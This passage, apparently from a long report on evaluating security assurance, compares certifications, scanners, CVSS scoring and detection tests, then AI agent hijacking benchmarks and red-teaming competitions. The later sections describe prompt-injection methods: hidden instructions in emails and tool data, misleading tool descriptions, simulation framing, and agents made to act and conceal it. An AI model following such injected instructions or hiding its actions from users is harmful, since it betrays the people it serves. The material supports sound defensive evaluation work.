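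### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

To tell whether certified products are better or worse than others, researchers need data on uncertified products as well as on flaws in certified ones. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* makes this comparison possible for websites. It covers about half a million popular sites, a few of which displayed privacy seals from TRUSTe or from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau.

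Edelman judged the sites by test results from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software entered a new email address into every sign-up form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
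| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should increase a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. The TRUSTe seal was more common among untrustworthy sites. About 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had it, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

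Sites with forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple sites can, and they may also be more likely to buy a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis with only sites that had these features, and TRUSTe's members were still significantly less trustworthy than non-members.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because if most applicants are bad sites, a certifier can reject the worst, improve the rest, and still have members who are worse than the average site. TRUSTe's rules also didn't limit how many emails a site could send or prohibit spyware in its downloads. A site could therefore follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests, and visitors who saw the seal were unlikely to know this.

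The evidence is weak for Edelman's view that BBBOnLine had a better result because its checks were more detailed. Only three BBBOnLine members were untrustworthy, and none of the differences in his regressions was statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate had the opposite sign. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

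TRUSTe also missed serious problems when users reported them. According to Edelman, it investigated Gratis Internet in 2004 after complaints and cleared the company. A lawsuit by New York's Attorney General later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints about its members from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

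### The allegations against Delve

The most prominent recent case so far rests on allegations. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that sells software for preparing security audits, of faking its customers' compliance. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleges that the company produced false evidence, skipped major requirements and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that approved the reports without real checks. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations concern SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification, which are the kinds of document that the invoice company's two suppliers hold.

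Delve disputes parts of these claims. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, describes the matter as unresolved and such practices as probably not the norm, but adds that nobody can tell how widespread they are. The case is therefore no basis for estimating how many SOC 2 reports are unreliable.

If the allegations are true, this failure is worse than that of the lenient laboratory, which at least examines the product, so a buyer can discount its results. A report with invented tests contains no information about the supplier's security, yet may look identical to a good one. Software that collects evidence automatically can make honest audits cheaper, but the auditor still has to check the evidence and reach a conclusion independently.

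Mondaq recommends asking who performed the audit and whether they had a conflict of interest. It also advises suspicion when dozens of organisations all report no incidents. The buyer of an invoice agent could also ask Supplier B's auditor which systems it sampled and on what dates. A real auditor should be able to answer from its working papers, if the supplier gives permission.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

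Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme offers evidence about actual losses. It requires organisations to have five kinds of basic technical control, such as installing updates and limiting who has access to accounts. For the ordinary certificate, the organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems.

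British organisations with a turnover below £20 million get free insurance with Cyber Essentials certification if it covers the whole organisation. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites an NCSC figure that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. The NCSC later put the difference at 92%, based on data from the company that provides the free insurance. At the scheme's tenth anniversary in 2024, a UK government minister cited the 92% figure and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

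Organisations choose whether to get certified, so the figure does not prove this. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible organisations had a certificate in February 2024. Take-up also varies greatly with size. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) reports that the certificates issued in the year to June 2026 were equivalent to about 52% of large employers but only 1.4% of those in the smallest category. Pye Tait Consulting reports the insurance figure without the number of claims or any adjustment for size or industry.

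Suppose that the certificate has no effect at all. Careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have a 10% chance. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of uncertified ones are, the average rates are:

- Certified: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%
- Uncertified: 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.1%

Certified firms would then make 84% fewer claims, even though certification had changed nothing.

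This example works only if the firms differ greatly, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, while none were mitigated without them. This is good evidence that the controls work against simple attacks, but weaker evidence for the certificate, because many firms might have used the controls anyway. Respondents to Pye Tait Consulting's survey of 606 current and former certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have done so. The evaluators suggest that these organisations may already have been more security-minded, or may have been overconfident about what they would have done.

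Claims are an imperfect count of attacks, as database entries are of flaws. The free policy covers only £25,000, so organisations that already have larger policies elsewhere may never claim on it.

The minister also said that organisations which require certification from their suppliers and other third parties suffer fewer incidents through those third parties. The survey offers little support for this. Of the 315 respondents who answered a question about it, 8% had noticed a reduction in incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risks, 35% had not, and 57% were unsure or found it too difficult to say.

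The insurer could learn more by comparing the same firms' claims before and after certification. It could also look separately at firms that got certified only because a customer's contract required it, since these are less likely to be unusually careful. Even then, it could not be sure that certification had caused a fall in claims. Kirbys Solicitors, a small law firm in the evaluation, had recently invested in new IT when it decided to seek certification, so a fall in its claims could have come from the new IT or from certification.

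If certified suppliers have fewer breaches, the certificate helps a buyer choose between suppliers, even if it only identifies those that were already careful. But the certificate may become less useful as more buyers demand it. Several of Britain's largest banks have joined the NCSC in promoting Cyber Essentials in supply chains. If careless suppliers get certified to keep their customers, the gap in claims between certified and uncertified suppliers will shrink unless certification makes those careless suppliers more secure.

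## Experiments with assessors and comparative tests of ordinary IT products

Insurance claims and vulnerability counts reflect the assessor's work, but also all the other differences between certified and uncertified companies. An experimenter can remove these differences by giving several assessors the same system. If the assessors disagree about that system, a buyer who sees different results for two products cannot tell whether the products differ or only the assessors do.

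### One website, six scanners

Shops that take card payments online must show their bank that they meet the card industry's security rules, the PCI Data Security Standard. Most small shops do this by filling in a self-assessment questionnaire and passing a quarterly scan, in which a scanning company probes the website over the internet with automated tools. Only large ones need a visit from an auditor.

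For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop with 35 flaws to test the scanners. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and under the industry's rules a merchant must repair 26 of the 29 before it gets a certificate. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, starting with every flaw in place each time. After each company's first scan, they repaired only what that company demanded and ordered another scan, to see which flaws a certified shop could still have.

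| Scanner | On the industry's approved list | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because Scanner 4 runs on Scanner 1's technology, at about a sixth of the price.

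All six companies certified a shop that still sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. None found either of the two SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker type database commands into a login form. Scanner 2 wrongly reported an SQL injection in the currency menu, so the researchers had to change harmless code to get that scanner's certificate.

The companies also disagreed about flaws they had all found. Every scanner detected that the shop's database accepted connections from the whole internet, which should mean automatic failure under the industry's guidelines. Only Scanners 2 and 5 failed the shop for it, while the others listed it as a minor point and issued the certificate. The approved companies required between 10 and 21 repairs for a certificate, so a merchant who wanted to do as little work as possible had good reason to compare companies before choosing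 one.

Approval involves a trial on a test site, supervised by the industry council, so every approved company had already passed a broadly similar test. Merchants cannot use the study to choose a better scanner, because some of the companies forbid customers to publish benchmark results and the researchers withheld all the names. The experiment covers one website and a handful of automated services, but not auditors who visit in person.

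Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 live shops, using 17 tests that would not disturb a working website. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from other companies without checking whether they had been altered. More seriously, 14% did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection. The researchers assumed that these shops had passed their scans, since banks require it, but did not see their certificates. Some shops may also have changed their websites since the last scan. The 86% figure is therefore better evidence of how secure the shops were than of how well the scanners worked.

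### How much of the agreement is luck

Assessors can agree often without being consistent. Two laboratories that each passed 95% of products at random would agree on about 90% of them, simply because both pass almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the assessors agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each assessor chooses each answer. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals the level expected by chance, and negative when it is below that level.

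Scanners 5 and 6 each found 16 of the 29 flaws, but the flaw-by-flaw results show that they found different sets. A merchant who saw only the totals might think the two were interchangeable.

| | Scanner 6 found it | Scanner 6 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 5 found it | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Scanner 5 missed it | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 29 |

The scanners agreed on 13 + 10 = 23 flaws, or 79%. If each had picked its 16 flaws at random, the probability of both finding a given flaw would have been (16/29)² ≈ 0.30, and of both missing it (13/29)² ≈ 0.20, so they would have agreed about 51% of the time. κ measures how far their agreement went from chance (0) to perfect (1). It is (0.79 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.58 when calculated from unrounded figures.

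Ten of those 23 agreements are flaws that both scanners missed. Kappa counts shared misses as agreement, so Scanners 1 and 4 would score a perfect 1 although neither found any of the eight planted flaws in the shop's own application code. A high kappa means that it hardly matters which assessor the supplier hires. It doesn't measure whether the assessors are right, or whether two AI models are right when they judge if an attack succeeded. Checking that requires knowing the correct answers, which is why Rahaman and colleagues planted the flaws themselves.

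### Severity scores that change with the rater

After finding a flaw, an assessor has to decide how serious it is. The payment-card rules require merchants to repair any flaw that scores at least 4.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The assessor answers eight questions about the flaw, such as whether the attacker needs a password, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Different assessors are supposed to give the same flaw the same score.

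Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, gave written descriptions of flaws to 196 people who used CVSS at work, with 6.5 years' experience on average. Each person rated four of eight flaws. One was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker plant malicious code on a web page and run it in every visitor's browser. The raters had to say whether the attack requires any action by a user. Under the official guidance, it does, because the victim has to open the page, but only 58% of the raters gave that answer.

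They did no better on "scope", which records whether a flaw in one component can harm others beyond its own security boundary. For each of the five flaws that the researchers analysed for scope, about 60% of the raters said no and 40% said yes. One participant said, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which suits large numbers of raters and is close to zero when answers are random. It never reached 0.1 for scope. A buyer who wants to connect products from different suppliers would particularly want reliable scope ratings.

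The rater's answer about scope can decide whether a shop passes. For example, a flaw might be reachable over the internet but hard to exploit, require both a login and a click by the victim, and let an attacker see and alter a little data. Under the version 3.1 formula, which the participants used, this flaw scores 3.7 if the rater thinks the scope is unchanged and 4.4 if not. The shop must repair the flaw at 4.4 but not at 3.7. Version 4.0 has since replaced the scope question with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and the systems around it.

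Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% put at least one of the repeated flaws in a different severity category, such as "high" instead of "medium". Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. The share ranged from 34% for a server that reveals its software version to 56% for a missing protection on browser cookies. Since the same person often rates the same flaw differently on another day, much of the disagreement between assessors may have little to do with differences in skill or strictness.

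Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of raters had never read them.

The researchers deliberately chose questions that experts had called difficult, so the figures would probably be lower for a typical set of flaws. The participants also worked alone from short descriptions. At work, 55% of them have colleagues who always or often review their scores, which should catch some mistakes. But buyers can't tell from most of the assessment reports they see whether anyone reviewed the scores.

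### One attack for every product

In a comparative test, one assessor runs the same attack against many products, which avoids disagreement between assessors. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, has done this since 2018 in its ATT&CK Evaluations of endpoint detection software, which monitors a company's computers and alerts staff to intruders.

IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, a German trade article, explains the method. MITRE imitates the documented behaviour of a real group of attackers, using the same tools in the same order, and records at each step whether the product raised an alert and how informative the alert was. In the 2025 round, MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, in an attack that abused stolen identities and cloud services, and Mustang Panda, in an attack that began with phishing emails and ended with data theft. Each of the eleven participating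 products was tested on all 90 steps of the two attacks.

MITRE publishes the step-by-step results without scores or rankings, and says that the evidence should let organisations decide which products fit their own needs. This is sensible, because a single ranking would mislead some buyers. In the 2025 data, one product gave no alerts of the two most informative grades at any of the 62 steps of the Scattered Spider attack, but gave such alerts at 23 of the 28 steps of the other attack. A company that keeps everything in the cloud should avoid this product, while one that mainly fears malicious email attachments might be happy with it.

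Suppliers calculate their own scores. Palo Alto Networks (2025) claims "100% technique-level detections" in its two most recent rounds, and Field Effect (2026) claims useful detections at 100% of the attack steps in 2024. These claims may be accurate by the suppliers' own definitions, but the scores depend heavily on those definitions. In 2021, a single step could produce several detections, so a supplier that divided detections by steps could score more than 100%. An analyst quoted in SecurityWeek warns that a supplier claiming 100% has probably shown only the flattering results, used unrealistic settings, or treated the evaluation as a contest.

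IT-Administrator counted the 2025 results more strictly, including only alerts of the two most informative grades that came without a change of settings. Three products detected 89 or 90 of the 90 steps and raised no false alarms on the harmless activity that MITRE had mixed in. The median product detected 33 steps and the weakest detected ten. These gaps would matter to almost any buyer, but to see them a buyer had to work through the raw data or find someone who had. MITRE avoids a misleading total by not ranking products, but this leaves suppliers to calculate totals in which they have an interest.

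Buyers also can't compare a product's results from year to year. MITRE has changed its measures several times and imitates different attackers in each round, so a higher number in 2025 than in 2021 does not show that the product has improved.

### Notice, settings and disputes

MITRE also names the attackers months in advance and lets suppliers adjust their settings during the test, though it marks any detection that follows such a change. IT-Administrator points out that a marked detection shows only that the supplier can make its product catch an attack it already knows about. This helps a buyer only if somebody will do the same work on the buyer's own network.

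Tests of antivirus products raise similar issues, and the industry has written rules for them. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) brings together testers and suppliers. Its protocol (AMTSO, 2019) specifies what information the two sides must give each other and how. AMTSO's stated aim is to make tests fair for suppliers and transparent for buyers. A tester who follows the protocol announces the test in advance and publishes a plan covering the method, settings, scoring and how suppliers can dispute results. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) is a recent example, written on AMTSO's template.

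*Notice* protects a supplier from a tester who installs the product incorrectly or tests an old version. It also gives the supplier time to prepare. A tester can limit how much this skews the results by announcing the rules and the schedule but keeping the attacks secret. MITRE also discloses many of the attacks in advance, because it wants suppliers to improve their products as they prepare.

*Equal configuration* can mean different things. The supplier Sophos has published principles for fair testing that accept either default settings for every product or settings that each supplier chooses as best practice. Both treat suppliers equally, but they can produce opposite rankings. Suppose product A stops 90% of attacks with its default settings and 92% after its supplier has tuned it, while product B goes from 70% to 98%. Tuning therefore moves B from second place to first. The default results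 are probably more useful to the invoice company, which has no security team. A bank with twenty specialists would learn more from the tuned results, if those specialists can reproduce the suppliers' tuning.

Giving suppliers the right to dispute results mostly corrects the mistakes that lower their scores. Suppose a tester makes eight mistakes in 100 attacks on a product, recording four blocked attacks as successful and four successful attacks as blocked. The mistakes cancel out, so the original score is correct. But the supplier has reason to challenge only the first four, and correcting those leaves its score four points too high. A smaller rival that cannot spare anyone to check the logs keeps its original score. Publishing the disputes would let readers see how much they had changed the results. Better still, the tester could recheck a random sample of results, disputed or not.

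### Who takes part

All these tests are voluntary, and MITRE's has lost most of its participants. It had 30 suppliers in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025 (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*). All three said they wanted to use their resources elsewhere, which for Microsoft included its own security programme and product development (Selvaraj, 2025, *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*).

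Palo Alto Networks left MITRE's test after two rounds in which it claimed perfect results. A supplier with a perfect score has little to gain from another test and a lot to lose. Other suppliers may leave because they expect to do badly. MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, told Infosecurity that his team makes the test harder every year and may have gone too far in 2025. MITRE is in a similar position to the strict laboratory, since suppliers who dislike a demanding test can go elsewhere.

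MITRE has tried to win back former participants in its tests. It set up an advisory council in February 2026 to support the ATT&CK programme's long-term future, and MITRE (2026) advertises a unified scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results" for the 2026 round. Field Effect, which took part in 2024 but not in 2025, announced in May that it would return.

Several large suppliers, including Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Sophos, have meanwhile joined PIVOT, a new programme run by the British testing company SE Labs. CrowdStrike and Sophos also stayed in MITRE's 2025 round. SE Labs began its simulated attacks in July 2026 and expects to publish the results in January 2027. It will first let analysts from the research firms Gartner and Forrester examine the evidence. Unlike MITRE, it will also publish rankings, according to Solicitors Journal's *Major cyber security vendors support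 new testing model* (2026). PIVOT follows each attack to its end, so buyers should be able to tell whether a product stopped the intruder or only raised an alert while the intruder carried on.

Other testers attract suppliers by hiding failures. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products met its 92% threshold against 50 attack scenarios, but does not name the other three. If a supplier isn't on the list of 11, a buyer cannot tell whether its product failed or never entered. The policy probably persuades cautious suppliers to take part, and those that fail may learn something useful, but it withholds the information a buyer would most want. A buyer can at least ask an unlisted supplier whether its product was tested.

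### The buyer's own network

Even a well-run comparative test shows only how products perform on the tester's network. MITRE uses a fairly small mixture of Windows, Linux and cloud systems. IT-Administrator notes that real companies also have old machines, several generations of software and lists of exceptions that have grown over the years, and that these cause most of the problems. The invoice company, for example, might have set its detection software to ignore the folder where its accounting program stores files, to stop constant warnings. A product that had detected all 90 steps in the laboratory would then miss an intruder who used that folder.

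Staff time is also part of the configuration. MITRE measured only detection until 2023 and started counting false alarms in 2024. In that year's round, one participant produced more than a million alerts over three scenarios, according to a Forrester analysis that IT-Administrator cites. Such a product could have an excellent detection rate and still be useless to a company with two IT employees. MITRE's count of false alarms is only a rough guide to this burden, because it covers only the harmless activities that the testers included, and such activities differ between companies.

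IT-Administrator advises buyers to ask for any independent test from the past three years, because insisting on MITRE's would exclude much of the market. A buyer may then have a MITRE result for one product and an SE Labs result for the other, and the two tests use different attacks and scoring. To choose between the products, the buyer could install both on a few of its own computers, keep its usual exceptions, run the same attack against each, and have its usual staff read the alerts.

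## Running the same attacks on different AI systems

The invoice company would learn little from comparing its two agents in the same way, by sending both of them one malicious invoice. Attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, and a small change of wording can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Researchers first dealt with this by collecting many attacks into a fixed set. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, gives an agent routine tasks in simulated office, travel, chat and banking software and hides malicious instructions in the data the agent reads. The tester counts how often the agent follows these instructions.

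That count can be badly misleading. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on new attacks for this model, which they developed on some of the office tasks and tested on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent.

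### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

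The researchers used programs that repeatedly propose an attack, observe the result and revise the attack. They also held an online competition with more than 500 people. One of the defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks almost never succeeded against this defence, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, adapting the attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that scan text for attacks, the best still let 71% through.

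Fixed sets of attacks overstate security partly because developers know the attacks and build their defences around them. Real attackers also don't pick at random from a published list. A defence that stops 98 of 100 known attacks has a 2% attack success rate on the test, but a criminal who finds one new trick that works will use it every time.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defence. Few invoice fraudsters are that well equipped, and the researchers accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks. They also varied the method, choosing whichever seemed most likely to break each defence, and warn against using their figures to rank the defences.

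Comparing products is difficult because identical attacks favour a supplier that has already seen them, while tailored attacks mean that the agents no longer face the same test. The best solution is probably to have the same people or program attack each agent, with the same information, time and number of attempts. They could choose how to use these against each agent.

### Two public competitions

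Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, comes fairly close to testing different AI systems with the same attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition that UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios, for $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges made the first decision on each claimed success, and experts from UK AISI heard appeals. In about 1.8 million attempts, participants made the agents break their rules more than 62,000 times. Every model failed in every scenario. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

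The next competition concentrated on hidden attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks. Some agents called tools, some wrote code and some operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened. For example, an agent checking a user's email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program usually checked the action, and an AI model usually judged the answer.

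Participants made about 272,000 attack attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The second competition also required concealment, and the two papers count attempts differently, so the fall from the previous year's 27.1% does not show that agents became much safer. The 2025 paper divides successes by user sessions and gets an average of 12.7% for all attacks, but dividing by attempts gives about 3.4%. In the later competition, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, but participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5%, but it failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

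The competition had strengths as a comparison of models. Gray Swan hid the models' names behind random aliases, most models were each attacked by between 130 and 160 people, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable. But participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The models' settings also differed, because Dziemian and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for most of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others.

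The overall ranking also doesn't show how failure rates differ between uses. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer and in 8.9% when it called tools. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 1.1% and 0.6%. The tool-calling figures are the relevant ones for a buyer whose agent will only call tools.

The suppliers OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped to design the scenarios, and employees of all but Amazon co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did particularly well. A supplier that helps to write a test has a better idea of what to train for, but these results do not show bias, and the aliases would have made it hard for participants to favour any supplier. Staff from UK AISI and CAISI also co-wrote the paper, and both bodies receive the full data, so they could check whether the results depend on particular scenarios.

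### Where the attacks come from

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could process it. Some of the ranking changed in this fixed test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, but it now failed 45% of the time, less often than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). Claude Opus 4.5 was still the strongest, failing 2.5% of the time.

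The results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. The attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A laboratory that used only those attacks would therefore have given Claude Opus 4.5 a perfect score, although people had broken that model in a third of the scenarios.

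One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If a company runs two agents on different models so that one can catch the other's mistakes, the same attack may therefore fool both.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions are especially useful for models that already resist known attacks. The competitions also need to be repeated, because developers have already replaced many of the models in these rankings. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held several more rounds by August 2026.

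### American and Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published its own evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The announcement gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, which could be 1% for the American models and 12% for DeepSeek's, or 8% and 96%.

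In the same announcement, the US commerce secretary declared that American AI dominates. CAISI is independent of the suppliers, but it belongs to a government that wants some of them to win. CAISI was more careful than the secretary, warning in remarks quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk that the measurements have known limitations and that the report does not assert that any model is generally superior.

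A later comparison, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), comes closer to keeping the attacker the same. It tested models as agents with simulated email, calendars and documents. The malicious instructions covered four tasks and arrived by three routes. CAISI used one set of scenarios to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model, task and route, then measured that attack's success rate on another set. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

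CAISI then had a program search for attacks tailored to each model, trying one new candidate at each step, and repeated the search five times. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist attack for longer than the other downloadable models, but not as long as the closed American ones. Judged only by the public attacks, it would have seemed impossible to hijack. This second test covered just one malicious task and one route, so the ranking may differ for other tasks and routes.

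The models also ran in different configurations. CAISI tested the American models with their suppliers' filters switched on, as customers receive them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters, as a company hosting the model itself might. Both setups are realistic, but the test therefore compared finished services with a model on its own. CAISI notes that the online service run by GLM-5.2's developer might give different results.

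Security testers could also use some of CAISI's practices for capability tests. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them by their results. The model did worse on some tests that DeepSeek's own report had left out. For GLM-5.2, CAISI first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. This check protects the supplier from the tester's mistakes without letting the supplier control the test.

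### When the user is the attacker

The invoice company worries mostly about strangers, but other buyers need to know whether their own users can jailbreak a model. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 models for resistance to jailbreaks. It graded each model's responses to harmful requests, first without jailbreaks and then with publicly known ones. It calls the difference between the two scores the resilience gap. All 39 models did worse under attack.

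The gap between a system's normal score and its score under attack can mislead buyers. If one system scores 95 out of 100 normally and 80 under attack, while another scores 70 and 65, the second has the smaller gap but is worse in both conditions. The score under attack is therefore the better guide. Public jailbreaks also have the usual weakness of a fixed set of attacks. Buyers can't yet use these results to choose a system, because MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which MLCommons labels a draft, leaves out the systems' names.

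The length of an attack can also matter a lot. The network company Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attacks made in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. The two success rates for the same model differed by as much as 35 percentage points in one direction (Nova Lite) and 55 in the other (Gemini 3 Pro). A ranking based on single-message attacks could easily be wrong for a chatbot that has long conversations with customers.

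*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by attack cost instead of success rate. FAR.AI tested the models under identical conditions and ranked them by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost would be a useful measure for hijacking too, because a buyer could compare it with what the attacker would be likely to gain. Suppose an attack costs €5,000 to develop and has a one in ten chance of stealing €8,400 from each company it targets. The attacker would expect to lose money by targeting one company, but could expect to take €840,000 by targeting 1,000 customers of the same agent.

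### Agents connected through MCP

Most of these tests use simulated tools, but *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) connected agents to real ones, both harmless and malicious, through the Model Context Protocol. It ran 12 types of attack against ten agents, with 405 tools and 2,000 attack instances. The attacks covered the whole process of using a tool, from misleading names and descriptions that influence which tool the agent picks to false error messages and malicious text in the results. A test that used only malicious emails would cover just a few of these attacks.

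The more capable models in this test were more vulnerable, apparently because they were better at calling tools and following instructions. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak, statistically insignificant tendency in the opposite direction. The two results may be compatible. An agent that cannot use a tool is hard to misuse through that tool, but this is not a good reason to choose it. The MSB researchers therefore added a score that combines resistance to attack with performance on the legitimate task.

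The application that contains the model also affects whether attacks succeed. *MCPSecBench* (2025) covers 17 types of attack on the Claude, OpenAI and Cursor platforms. Some weaknesses affected all three, but the success of attacks from malicious servers varied considerably between platforms and models. A test of a model in one application is therefore weak evidence of the same model's security in another.

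MCP itself may make attacks easier. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports that the same attack scenarios succeeded 7 to 15 percentage points more often through MCP than without it. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper gives the earlier results only as ranges or limits. For AgentDojo, for example, it compares a 38.7% success rate through MCP with an original rate of "<25%".

### One model, two scores

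A harness is the software that gives a model its task, keeps track of earlier steps and carries out its actions. The harness and the prompt can change a score even when the model stays the same. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5% to 10% worse on mathematics tests without a prompt its developer recommends. CAISI also tends to report lower scores than other evaluators on one programming benchmark. It thinks this is probably because of differences in prompts, surrounding software and the amount of text a model may process.

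CAISI generally ran its agent tests in one standard harness, which is right for comparing models. But a customer buys a model together with its surrounding software, so someone choosing between finished products may learn more by testing each in its supplier's own harness. The invoice company is choosing between finished products, so it should give its two agents the same tools, data and permissions but run each in its supplier's harness.

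### Judges and other choices

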